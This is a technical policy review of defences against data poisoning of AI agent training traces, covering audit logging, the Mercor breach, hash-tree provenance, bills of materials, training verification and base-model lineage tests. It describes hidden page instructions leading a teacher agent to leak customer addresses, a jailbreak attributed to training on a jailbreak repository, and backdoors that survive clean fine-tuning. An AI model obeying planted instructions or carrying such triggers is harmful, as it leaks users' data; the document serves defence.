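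The log should also record the exact version of the teacher model and of any software that generated tasks or simulated an environment. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and vehicles, points out that one compromised generator can produce many poisoned demonstrations, which then affect models that were never exposed to the original attack. If a developer later learns that a version was faulty, they can use the log to find the traces to discard. A model's name may not be enough to identify the version. An opinion piece in Business Today says that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% on one benchmark over three months, without a published list of changes.

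With these records, the auditor can repeat a sample of tasks on clean copies of the sites. The teacher version and the instructions should stay the same, so that only the page differs. Each task needs several runs because a model may act differently each time. If the teacher sent the customer's address away on the original page but never does in ten runs on the clean copy, the page is the likely cause. Sampling by site and tool is better than sampling by trace, because a random sample of traces would consist mostly of visits to the busiest sites and might miss a small site that an attacker controls.

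Finally, the auditor checks who contributed each trace and who has been able to change it since. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that anyone who can write to the storage can alter training data, and that a compromised software package could do so without being noticed. A crawler or data-cleaning script therefore needs the same scrutiny as an employee with editing rights. The coalition recommends restricting access, logging each use and verifying that files are intact. Developers can use hashes and signed records to verify the files.

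### Contractors, vendors and recorded employees

Traces recorded by people need a different audit emphasis because environment poisoning of the kind in the experiment should have little effect on them. A person shopping for a kettle doesn't see instructions hidden in the page and carries on shopping, so the recording pairs the attacker's content with normal behaviour. The risk returns if a contractor secretly uses an AI agent to do the work, which is one reason to check how contributors did their tasks as well as who they are.

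The people who produce the data can also sabotage it, and there are so many of them that they are hard to vet. Mercor, for example, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*.

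If 30,000 people contributed equally to one dataset, each would supply about 0.003% of it, and an attacker would need about 300 of them to control 1%. But specialised projects are smaller, and in one with 50 contractors, each would supply 2%, close to the poisoned share that was enough in the web experiment. A reviewer should therefore check each contributor's share of the dataset rather than the size of the vendor's workforce. Capping that share would be a simple control, as long as the vendor can tell when one person is using several accounts.

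Contractors' working conditions also affect security. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor's contractors often don't know whose AI they are training and that their contracts can end without warning. The secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to join a chosen company's project, but abrupt dismissals may create resentful former contractors who recently had access.

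Employees whose work is recorded, like those at Meta, are easier to identify than contractors because their employer has already vetted them and knows who used each computer. Their sessions are harder to audit in other ways, because they run across internal systems and the live web, which an auditor can't easily copy to rerun a session, and because a full log of what employees read would intrude on their privacy.

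A developer who buys traces can't do most of this directly and has to rely on the vendor. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, proposes a "Know Your Supplier" rule. Organizations would check whether their data and model suppliers have suitable protections against both ordinary security failures and those specific to AI.

Sherman argues that much of the work needs no new methods, because existing security practice covers theft and leaks. He names two exceptions, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks, and wants developers to filter out poisoned data because access controls would not stop it. He is right about traces that are already bad when they arrive, but restrictions on editing still help prevent tampering with good traces in storage.

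Sherman leaves AI agents out of his analysis to keep it simple. A buyer of agent traces would also want to ask which sites and tools the vendor used, whether it kept copies of what was on them, whether it can link each trace to a contributor, whether it allows contributors to use AI, and who can edit a trace after recording. A vendor that can't answer these questions may still have good data, but neither the vendor nor the buyer has much basis for saying that it does.

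Auditors also have reason to ask who owns the collected data. Lawsuits described in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers, sharing the resulting data with clients, and training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If a vendor did pass on such material, the buyer would be training on recordings from a source no one had reviewed.

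### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and through it they reached Mercor. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers published two malicious versions on 24 March, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched for passwords and access keys and sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to it. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used in its release process.

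Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected contractors in June, confirms that the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and that the intruder downloaded data. A release that was available for less than an hour thus led to almost a week of access. The intruder reportedly got in with a compromised credential for Mercor's private network, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which describes Mercor as the first organization to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

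Other details come only from the hackers. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

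The LiteLLM compromise reached Mercor, a supplier of training data to leading AI companies. Mercor has confirmed that data was stolen. There is no public evidence that the intruder altered any training data, but they may have been able to change files as well as copy them. The notice is weak evidence that no data was altered, because its purpose is to tell people what happened to their personal information. A customer could check for changes by comparing Mercor's current data with copies received before 24 March, and could treat anything recorded or delivered during the following week with more suspicion.

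The case also shows the limits of vetting. Mercor told Nolan it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Few questionnaires would ask about a library that connects software to AI services. Asking how the vendor installs updates would have been more useful. LiteLLM says customers who ran its official container image, which fixed the exact version of each component, were not affected in March.

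A supplier's promise that it has improved its security since an incident offers only limited assurance. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October its release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, despite the protections added after March. This time the release also went to the company's container registries. Earlier versions were safe, so users who had pinned an older version and waited before upgrading would have avoided it. Checking the signature would not have helped, because the compromised pipeline had produced it.

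### Did DeepSeek R1 learn its jailbreak in training?

Banerjee and Aarne cite the 2025 DeepSeek R1 case as a real attack on training data, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Their source is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), published by 0DIN, which rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. According to the post, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny could switch off R1's restrictions without an internet connection, because DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

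The post cites the prompt's success as proof that R1 learned the jailbreaks in training. But the prompt asks the model to research what Pliny has written, so R1 could have found them during the conversation if web search was on. If search was off, R1 may have learned them in training, or its safeguards may have been weak enough to fail against many similar prompts. Figueroa and Pliny state that search played no part, but they describe no test that would rule it out.

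A similar case makes the search explanation more plausible. Pliny also broke the restrictions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and said he used the model's search tool to retrieve text he had put online months earlier. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich classifies this as indirect prompt injection and adds that it could easily become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories.

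No one has proven that the R1 case worked through training, so it should not count as a confirmed instance of poisoning. Because DeepSeek released R1's parameters, a researcher could test this by running the model offline and comparing the original prompt with one that names an invented person. If Pliny's name made the prompt much more effective, training would be the likely reason.

Either way, a teacher model with a search tool could come across such text while recording demonstrations, which would be another route to environment poisoning. If developers logged the teacher's searches and the pages it opened, they would know how the text got into the traces.

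### What an audit costs, and what the open web leaves out

Most of the logging takes little extra work once a developer has built it into the recorder, but repeat runs take much more. If a developer collected 20,000 traces on 5,000 sites and then repeated one task per site three times, that would add 15,000 runs, or three quarters of the original work. People would also have to investigate every difference between runs, and many differences would come from the teacher's ordinary variation.

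Auditing the software that collects the data adds to the cost. A typical AI system of around 50 open-source projects brings in about 12,000 further packages and 400 million lines of code, according to the Business Today article, written by academics at management schools in the United States and India. They think securing every component would be unaffordable and would reserve expensive controls for the few that most others depend on. In their example of a hospital system that reads chest scans, five of about 11,500 components lie on every path from a supply-chain fault to a missed diagnosis.

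In trace collection, the equivalents would be the recorder, the teacher model, the cleaning scripts and the storage, since every trace passes through them. A single website usually affects far fewer traces. It seems reasonable to audit the shared components fully and reserve repeat runs for sites that outsiders can edit or where the teacher model took an action with serious consequences. The authors warn against relying on the number of connections alone, because in their example one obscure settings file affects every patient. In trace collection, the minimum score for passing a quality filter could be such a setting.

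The procedure works least well on the open web. An auditor can make a clean copy of a sandboxed shop but may have no untampered version of a real one, and a copy saved after the tampering will reproduce the problem. The site's owner can change the page before the audit, or show auditors something different from what the teacher saw. An attacker doesn't even need to own the site if it publishes reviews or comments from strangers. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack that developers can look after the data they hold but can't fix the entire internet.

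A developer could avoid much of this by collecting only in sandboxes, but its agents would then practise on fewer kinds of page. Microsoft's Fara1.5 team used both live sites and replicas, and a developer who does the same could audit the live portion more heavily. When a public dataset comes without logs, an auditor has little to work with, because the pages may have changed or disappeared and the contributors may be unknown. The remaining options are to screen the traces as they stand, record new ones, or do without the data.

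## Keeping records that prove where data came from

An audit produces logs, saved pages and lists of contributors, but a reviewer can rely on them later only if nobody could have changed them without being detected. People who favor starting with provenance argue that nobody can fully inspect a large dataset, but a developer can record where each item came from, who has held it and whether it has changed.

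Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the limits of inspection with a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. In an experiment they cite, 250 documents totalling about 287,000 tokens were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could compensate by planting a thousand times as much. That would be about 287 million tokens, still less than 0.0003% of the training data.

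The calculation is different for a small set of agent traces. In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, planted behaviour began to appear with 225 poisoned samples. To get that many past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, an attacker would have to plant 225,000, several times the size of the whole dataset. But no known filter for traces is nearly that accurate. The best detection rate in the guard-model tests was 69.3%, and at that rate an attacker would need to plant only about 730.

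Records are most valuable once a source proves bad. Suppose a developer learns in June that a shop's pages have carried hidden instructions since March. With good records, the developer can list every trace from that shop since March, every dataset that included one of them, and every model trained on those datasets. Without them, the developer has to guess which models to retrain. According to *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), guidance from Google's cloud security team, provenance records also show which models incorporate a base model that turns out to be vulnerable.

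### From eight traces to one hash

The method comes from ordinary software security. For example, a vendor that has recorded eight shopping traces puts each one in a file with its origin (the saved pages, the version of the teacher model, the contributor and the time) and computes a hash of the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

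The vendor then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{12} &= H(h_1, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \quad h_{56} = H(h_5, h_6), \quad h_{78} = H(h_7, h_8) \\
h_{1234} &= H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \quad h_{5678} = H(h_{56}, h_{78}) \\
R &= H(h_{1234}, h_{5678})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_1$ to $h_8$ are the hashes of the eight files, and $R$ is the top hash. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. If anyone alters a trace or its record of origin, $R$ changes.

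A buyer who has only $R$ can check one trace without seeing the others. To prove that trace 3 belongs to the set, the vendor sends the trace's file and three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The buyer hashes the file to get $h_3$, combines $h_3$ with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines $h_{34}$ with $h_{12}$ to get $h_{1234}$, and combines $h_{1234}$ with $h_{5678}$. If the result equals $R$, trace 3 was in the set.

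Doubling the set adds one hash to this proof, so a set of $n$ traces needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes. A set of 45,000 traces needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, because 45,000 is between $2^{15}$ (32,768) and $2^{16}$ (65,536). The whole tree contains about 90,000 hashes and fits in three megabytes.

Next, the vendor signs $R$ with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm who vouched for the set. Anyone who stole the private key could sign anything. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore, a signing system widely used for open-source software, reduces this risk by using short-lived keys linked to the signer's online identity. Developers can sign model files in much the same way.

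The vendor then publishes the signed hash in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone remove or rewrite old ones unnoticed. The developer who buys the traces should check that the hash is in the log before training starts. A signature alone is poor evidence of when it was made, so a developer caught using bad data could sign a cleaner dataset afterwards and claim to have trained the model on it. A public log also makes it harder for a vendor to give customers different versions of what is supposedly the same dataset.

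Every later change needs its own entry. If a quality filter removes trace 6, the developer builds a new tree from the remaining seven and logs the old and new top hashes, the filter's version and the approver's name. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend write-once storage, regular re-hashing to catch silent changes, and approval by several people before anyone modifies a dataset. For synthetic data, they want a record of which model generated each sample. They consider this critical because, in research they cite, hidden traits passed from a teacher model to a student model only if both came from the same base model.

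When software cuts a four-step agent trace into four training samples, each sample gets a new hash that doesn't match the original trace's. The log therefore has to link every sample to its trace, or the chain of records breaks just before training.

*Atlas*, by Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), describes a system that automates much of this work. Software attached to each stage of development, from preparing data to deploying the model, produces a signed record of what went in, what came out and what happened in between. Sensitive steps run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can produce signed evidence of the code it is running. The team tried the system on two fine-tuning projects with small language models.

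*Atlas* is meant to protect against a dishonest cloud provider or a website that distributes altered datasets. But it assumes that the log's operator is honest and that the hardware has no known flaws, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) warn in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one graphics processor.

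### What the G7 agencies would have developers write down

A hash can show that a record is unchanged even if the record contains nothing useful. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which lists what an AI bill of materials should contain. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries issued it in collaboration with the European Commission.

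The list has seven clusters. One describes the bill of materials itself, including its author, date and signature. The others cover the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security measures and its performance indicators. The dataset cluster has ten fields, and the right-hand column below shows what a developer might enter in them for a set of shopping traces.

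| Field | What it should contain | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A name for the dataset | Shopping Traces 3 |
| Description | The main purpose, such as fine-tuning or evaluation | Fine-tuning a shopping agent; private dataset |
| Content | The subject matter and format | Screenshots, written reasoning and actions |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference | Number in the company's data catalogue |
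| Hash | A fingerprint of the dataset | The top hash of the tree |
| Provenance | Sources, creator, collection methods, processing and labelling, and how any synthetic data was made | Twelve shops, visited by a named version of the teacher model; three quality filters |
| Statistical properties | Figures such as the mean, median and range | Median of nine steps per trace |
| Sensitivity | Whether there is personal, copyrighted, financial, medical or national security data | Customers' names and addresses |
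| Dependency relationship | Software used to create or change the dataset, and any dataset it derives from | Versions of the recorder and filters |
| Licence | The terms of use | Internal use only |

The provenance field matters most for poisoning, but the guidance doesn't specify how much detail it needs. Its examples of collection methods are "web crawling" and "commercial agreements". A developer could fill in all ten fields truthfully and still be unable to find the traces from one bad shop. The guidance also has fields for a model's hash and the algorithm that produced it, but no algorithm field for a dataset's hash. A buyer who doesn't know the algorithm can't readily repeat the calculation.

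The document states that the elements are voluntary and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The agencies also acknowledge that a bill of materials alone is not enough to make the supply chain more secure, and want organisations to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) doubt that a list of optional elements can serve as a minimum. They find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. They would begin with a smaller set of fields that suppliers can fill in today. For datasets, these include the name, version, licence, direct supplier and some form of integrity check. They put original sources, lineage and processing history among the fields that are harder to standardise, but those fields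 would most help a reviewer worried about poisoning.

Some of the difficulty is technical, because a hash is hard to maintain for a very large or constantly changing collection, such as a shared folder of documents. The rest is commercial. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest model makers treat their training data and its lineage as trade secrets, so the information is often missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps as unknown. That seems right, because a reviewer can respond to an admitted gap, for instance by testing more heavily, but may not notice a field that was never there.

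Component lists for general software are moving in a similar direction. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations updated the minimum contents of these lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds the author's signature and a hash of each component. It applies to AI software but does not cover elements specific to AI.

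### Treating training as a software build

A bill of materials lists a system's components but doesn't explain how they were put together. For ordinary software, a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds a record of who or what built a program, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of everything the program depended on. If a published program doesn't match its record, someone may have swapped the file or interfered with the build.

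The same terms can describe training a model. The finished model corresponds to the program, the training code to the build instructions, and the base model and datasets to the dependencies. For the shopping agent, the record would contain the hash of the downloaded base model, the top hash of the traces, the version of the training code, its settings, and the hash of the resulting model. A reviewer who found a bad trace could then identify the dataset that contained it and the models trained on that dataset.

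Chuvakin gives several reasons why these records are harder to keep for AI than for software. Tools for tracking versions of datasets are less mature than those for code. Training takes a long time and often involves improvised steps that nobody records in one place. For example, an engineer may stop a run, change the mixture of data and restart from a saved copy. Developers also have to decide how much detail to record, from the name of a dataset down to individual data points. He advises them to start by recording where each component came from, who made or changed it, and which data and code went into it. Ideally, software should capture this information during the work, in a form that reveals tampering, and developers should make it searchable.

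SLSA records describe individual builds. A related framework, in-toto, checks a whole sequence of steps against a policy. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, it can confirm that only the expected parties carried out each step and that the steps happened in the right order. For traces, the policy might require a signature from the collection team on each recording, then one from the filtering service, before training can begin. This would catch someone adding traces after the filter had run, unless that person also controlled one of the keys.

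### Proving that a model learned from the declared data

A log entry shows that a dataset existed before training, but the developer could still have trained the model on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem. It builds on an earlier idea, proof of learning, in which a developer hands over a transcript of the training run and a checker repeats parts of it. Other researchers had found ways to forge such transcripts.

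In their scheme, the developer gives a trusted checker the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The first defence ties the training run to the data. Training begins from random parameter values and goes through the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. The developer has to compute this seed as

$$s = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \ldots, H(d_n), r\big),$$

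where $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the items in the dataset and $r$ is a random number that the developer chooses. Changing one item changes the seed and therefore the entire order. A developer can't easily invent a clean dataset afterwards that fits the existing checkpoints, because its items would have to come up in an order that those checkpoints don't reflect.

The second defence relies on the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen. The checker computes

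$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d, W),$$

where $L(d, W)$ is the error of checkpoint $W$ on item $d$, and $\bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W)$ is its average error on data kept out of training. If the developer really trained on an item just before a checkpoint, $M$ should on average jump at that checkpoint. Where something looks wrong, the checker repeats that part of the training and compares the results.

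Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run. The checks exposed a transcript that combined two different runs and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. They could also detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Checking 1% of the data took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

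The scheme is much weaker against data that the developer adds without declaring it. The memorisation test can't detect such data, because the checker doesn't know what to test for. Large additions changed the model's parameters by a suspicious amount, and repeating that segment of training confirmed the problem. But the team acknowledges that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. A few hundred extra traces would be a modest addition. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which many agents go through after fine-tuning, because the data doesn't exist until the agent produces it.

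Srivastava and colleagues take a more demanding approach, in which an auditor repeats the whole training run. The trainer and the auditor each store their checkpoints in a hash tree. If the top hashes differ, the two parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, so a judge needs to examine only that small part of the training.

The obstacle is that two types of graphics processor can give slightly different results for the same training run. They add long lists of numbers in different orders and round as they go, and the tiny differences grow. The team's solution is to calculate with extra precision, round the results regularly, and have the developer record which way borderline values were rounded so that the auditor can round them the same way. This produced identical models on three types of processor. But the largest had 117 million parameters, while the web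 agents in the poisoning experiments had 8 billion, almost 70 times as many. It is still unknown whether the results would match exactly at that size.

A zero-knowledge proof would spare the auditor this work. It is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the private data used. In principle, a developer could prove that a model came from a particular signed dataset without showing anyone the traces. But these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists one system that needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take about ten days, and the web agents are 800 times larger than that model.

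Researchers have responded by proving narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, such as a hospital's approved records, without proving each training step. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. This would help a hospital show that its model had used the approved records, but it wouldn't show a reviewer looking for poisoned data what else the model was trained on.

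Liang and colleagues propose a way to prove a model's test score without using its training data. The developer first commits to a finished model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameters. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then produces a certificate that proves the model's score without revealing the parameters. By adding up timings for the main operations, the team estimates that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The team cautions against reading the certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance, and it does not show which traces the model learned from.

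For now, a developer can easily prove that a dataset is unchanged, but not that a large model learned from that dataset and nothing else. Detailed records of the training run would help, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a major bottleneck if developers save the model's state at every step. For an agent with 8 billion parameters, one copy takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 steps would fill about 16 terabytes.

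### A valid signature on a poisoned trace

The main objection is that this whole process can work correctly on bad data. Suppose the kettle shop's page contains hidden instructions, and the teacher model follows them and sends the customer's address to an attacker. The recorder stores what happened accurately. The vendor hashes the file, adds it to the tree, signs the top hash and publishes it before training. A buyer who checks the trace finds that the hashes match, the signature is genuine and the log entry has the right date, but the trace will still teach an agent to leak addresses.

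Better cryptography would not keep out poisoned data when nobody has forged its records. All 1,242 poisoned samples in Boisvert and colleagues' web experiment could have had valid hashes and signatures. So could a trace that a hostile contractor signs with their own key.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls SLSA and in-toto strong sources of evidence about a file's identity, integrity and production, but warns against automatically treating them as proof that a system is safe. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) argue that the central problem extends beyond the provenance of files to how untrusted content influences an agent's actions.

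A provenance record can still narrow down when tampering could have happened. Once the vendor has signed and logged the top hash, nobody can alter a trace in storage or in transit without the change showing. That leaves the page, the contributor, the teacher model and the recording software as possible sources. After a breach like the one at Mercor, customers could compare the vendor's older datasets with hashes logged before the intruder arrived, even if they had kept no copies.

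The record also preserves evidence. If the saved page is part of the hashed file, a reviewer with a better detector two years later can examine the page as the teacher received it, even if the shop's owner has since cleaned up the live version. Records also help several companies remove data from the same bad source. A vendor that has sold the same traces to five developers can send them the hashes of the bad ones, and each developer can search its own records without showing the others any data. Logging contributors makes it possible to trace their submissions too. Friedman and Leiserson point to an attack on open-source software that investigators traced to a single contributor, whose real identity is still unknown. Even without a real name, a developer who had logged contributors could have pulled everything submitted from that account.

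This reply is convincing about damage control, but it depends on somebody discovering the bad source by other means. Until then the records look fine, and the agent may be in use. The records also need to be detailed enough. A developer who logged the pages behind each sample in the web experiment could remove the 1,242 poisoned samples, and any others from those pages, after learning which pages were tampered with. If the log had only the name of the dataset, all 54,000 or so samples would be suspect.

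## Verifying a base model's identity and lineage

A developer's records of its own traces don't cover the base model, which comes with whatever behaviour its earlier training gave it. People who would start a review with the base model argue that clean data can't protect a developer who builds on a compromised one. The attack can work even if every trace the developer collects is genuine, so filtering the traces won't stop it. Many developers build on the same few models, and Boisvert and colleagues warn that one compromised model could spread its backdoor to thousands of deployed agents.

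### Backdoors that outlast clean training

To test this, the team trained compromised models on traces that were 50% poisoned for τ-bench and 25% poisoned for WebArena. They then fine-tuned these models on clean data only, as a careful developer would. For τ-bench, they used 70 samples of airline tasks and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. For WebArena, they used the browsing dataset in which they had planted the backdoor, minus the poisoned samples. This gave clean training a good chance of removing the backdoor, because the samples showed the right behaviour on the same kinds of page where the model had learned the wrong behaviour.

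After training on thousands of clean examples, attack success was still above 90% on τ-bench and at 100% on WebArena. Task success rose at first, so a developer would have seen the agent improving. The team planted the τ-bench backdoor in retail traces, and it also worked when they tested it on airline tasks.

A likely reason is that clean traces don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model how to respond to it. The backdoored model already behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so training on them probably does little to change its other behavior, including the backdoor.

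The starting models were trained on a far higher share of poisoned data than the 1 to 5% typical of the team's other experiments, which probably made the backdoor harder to remove. An attacker who publishes a model could realistically use that much, because they control the whole training set and don't have to hide poisoned data in someone else's. The small size of the models is a bigger limitation, and in other research further fine-tuning did remove some backdoors. Clean fine-tuning may therefore sometimes remove a backdoor, but a developer can't count on it.

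Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a τ-bench model with a 5% poisoning rate. They used GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The agent trained on 200 clean retail tasks and received a reward only for completing them.

| Stage | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
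| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Task success rose by about ten percentage points, but the backdoor was unaffected. The team suggests studying rewards based on each step instead of only the outcome. But such rewards would have had little to penalize here, because the trigger never appeared in the practice tasks. A developer would probably need to make the agent misbehave before training could remove the backdoor, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

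This argument is strongest for developers who download their base models. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main threat, but they write about frontier companies, which usually train their own base models and so have no outside file to verify.

### Checking the file and its publisher

A reviewer needs separate checks to establish whether the downloaded file is the one the maker published, who published it, and which earlier models it came from.

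A developer can confirm that a downloaded file is the right one by comparing its hash with the one the maker published. A model often comes as several files, with further files for its settings and vocabulary. The developer should check all of them, because a changed settings file can also change how the model behaves. If the published hash is on the same page as the download, someone who takes over that page can replace both. A copy of the hash on the maker's own website or in a public log is better evidence.

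A model's maker can help developers verify who published it by signing a list of the hashes of all its files. Developers then check the signature against a key or online identity that they already know belongs to the maker. This check is necessary because an impostor can produce a valid signature with their own key.

An attacker can impersonate a model's maker on a public repository without breaking any cryptography, either by opening an account whose name differs from the maker's by one letter or by taking over the real account with a stolen password. In both cases, every hash on the page will match the attacker's files. Following a link from the maker's own website protects against lookalike names but not against a stolen account. A signature helps with a stolen account if the maker keeps the signing key outside that account.

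An impostor may not need a backdoored model, because some model files can run code when a developer opens them. The older file format of PyTorch, a popular neural network library, uses a Python feature called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding stored objects, and those instructions can include commands to the computer. Loading such a file, even just to inspect it, could give an attacker access to the machine, including any traces and passwords stored there.

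A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by storing only numbers and a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block. But the old format is still around. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, set out to index 41 base models but had to leave out four that were available only as PyTorch files. A reviewer can insist on safetensors where possible and open anything else on an isolated machine. Some repositories also include custom code that a model needs to run, and somebody should read it before running it.

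A safe file format such as safetensors protects the developer's computer but not the agent's users, since it can store a backdoored model's parameters as easily as a clean model's.

### Testing where a model came from

Hashes can't establish lineage, because any change to a model's parameters gives it a new hash. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) explains that the alternatives also have limits. Documentation depends on the distributor's honesty, and a watermark helps only if the maker inserted it before release.

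Documentation is often missing altogether. Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026. The site has a field for naming a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of models there had no documented parent.

Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests for ancestry based on the parameters themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that starts by assuming two models began from separate random values, then measures how unlikely their similarity would be if that were true.

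One version relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer. This order has no meaning, because shuffling the units consistently leaves the model's answers unchanged. But fine-tuning normally leaves each unit where it was. The test therefore matches every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches appear in the same order:

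$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(i - m_i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $m_i$ is the position of the match for unit $i$. With four units, matches at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 give $r = 1$. Matches at 3, 1, 4 and 2 give $r = 0$, about what we would expect from unrelated models. Real layers have thousands of units, so a score well above zero almost never happens by chance. The test converts $r$ into an exact probability, so the reviewer can choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

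Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, some of them descended from it, and identified all 69 related pairs. The tests worked even on a descendant that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. But anyone can defeat this first version of the tests by shuffling a model's units after fine-tuning. A second version still works after shuffling because it first matches the units by how they respond to inputs. It also works on models of different designs but, unlike the first, doesn't give an exact probability.

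Thakur and Khoury get around shuffling in another way. In each block of a model, one matrix of parameters, $W_{\text{in}}$, leads into the hidden units and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, leads out of them. Multiplying the two cancels the order of the units. Trained models all tend to share part of the result, so the method subtracts that part and compares what remains:

$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}, \qquad R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\, I$$

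In this formula, $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of $M$'s diagonal entries, $d$ is the number of rows, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the remainders $R$ from two models point in nearly the same direction, the models probably share an ancestor. The test doesn't show which model came first, and it requires models with the same number of layers and width.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for everyday use. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that is typically 15 gigabytes in full, then compares this sample with 37 known base models. It combines four kinds of evidence, including direct similarity between parameters and how much the parameters vary from layer to layer.

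Their tool can also examine merged models, which people make by averaging the parameters of several others. This matters for security because a merged model could inherit a backdoor from any of its parents. A sample $y$ from the merged model is approximately a weighted sum of samples $x_i$ taken at the same positions in its parents:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

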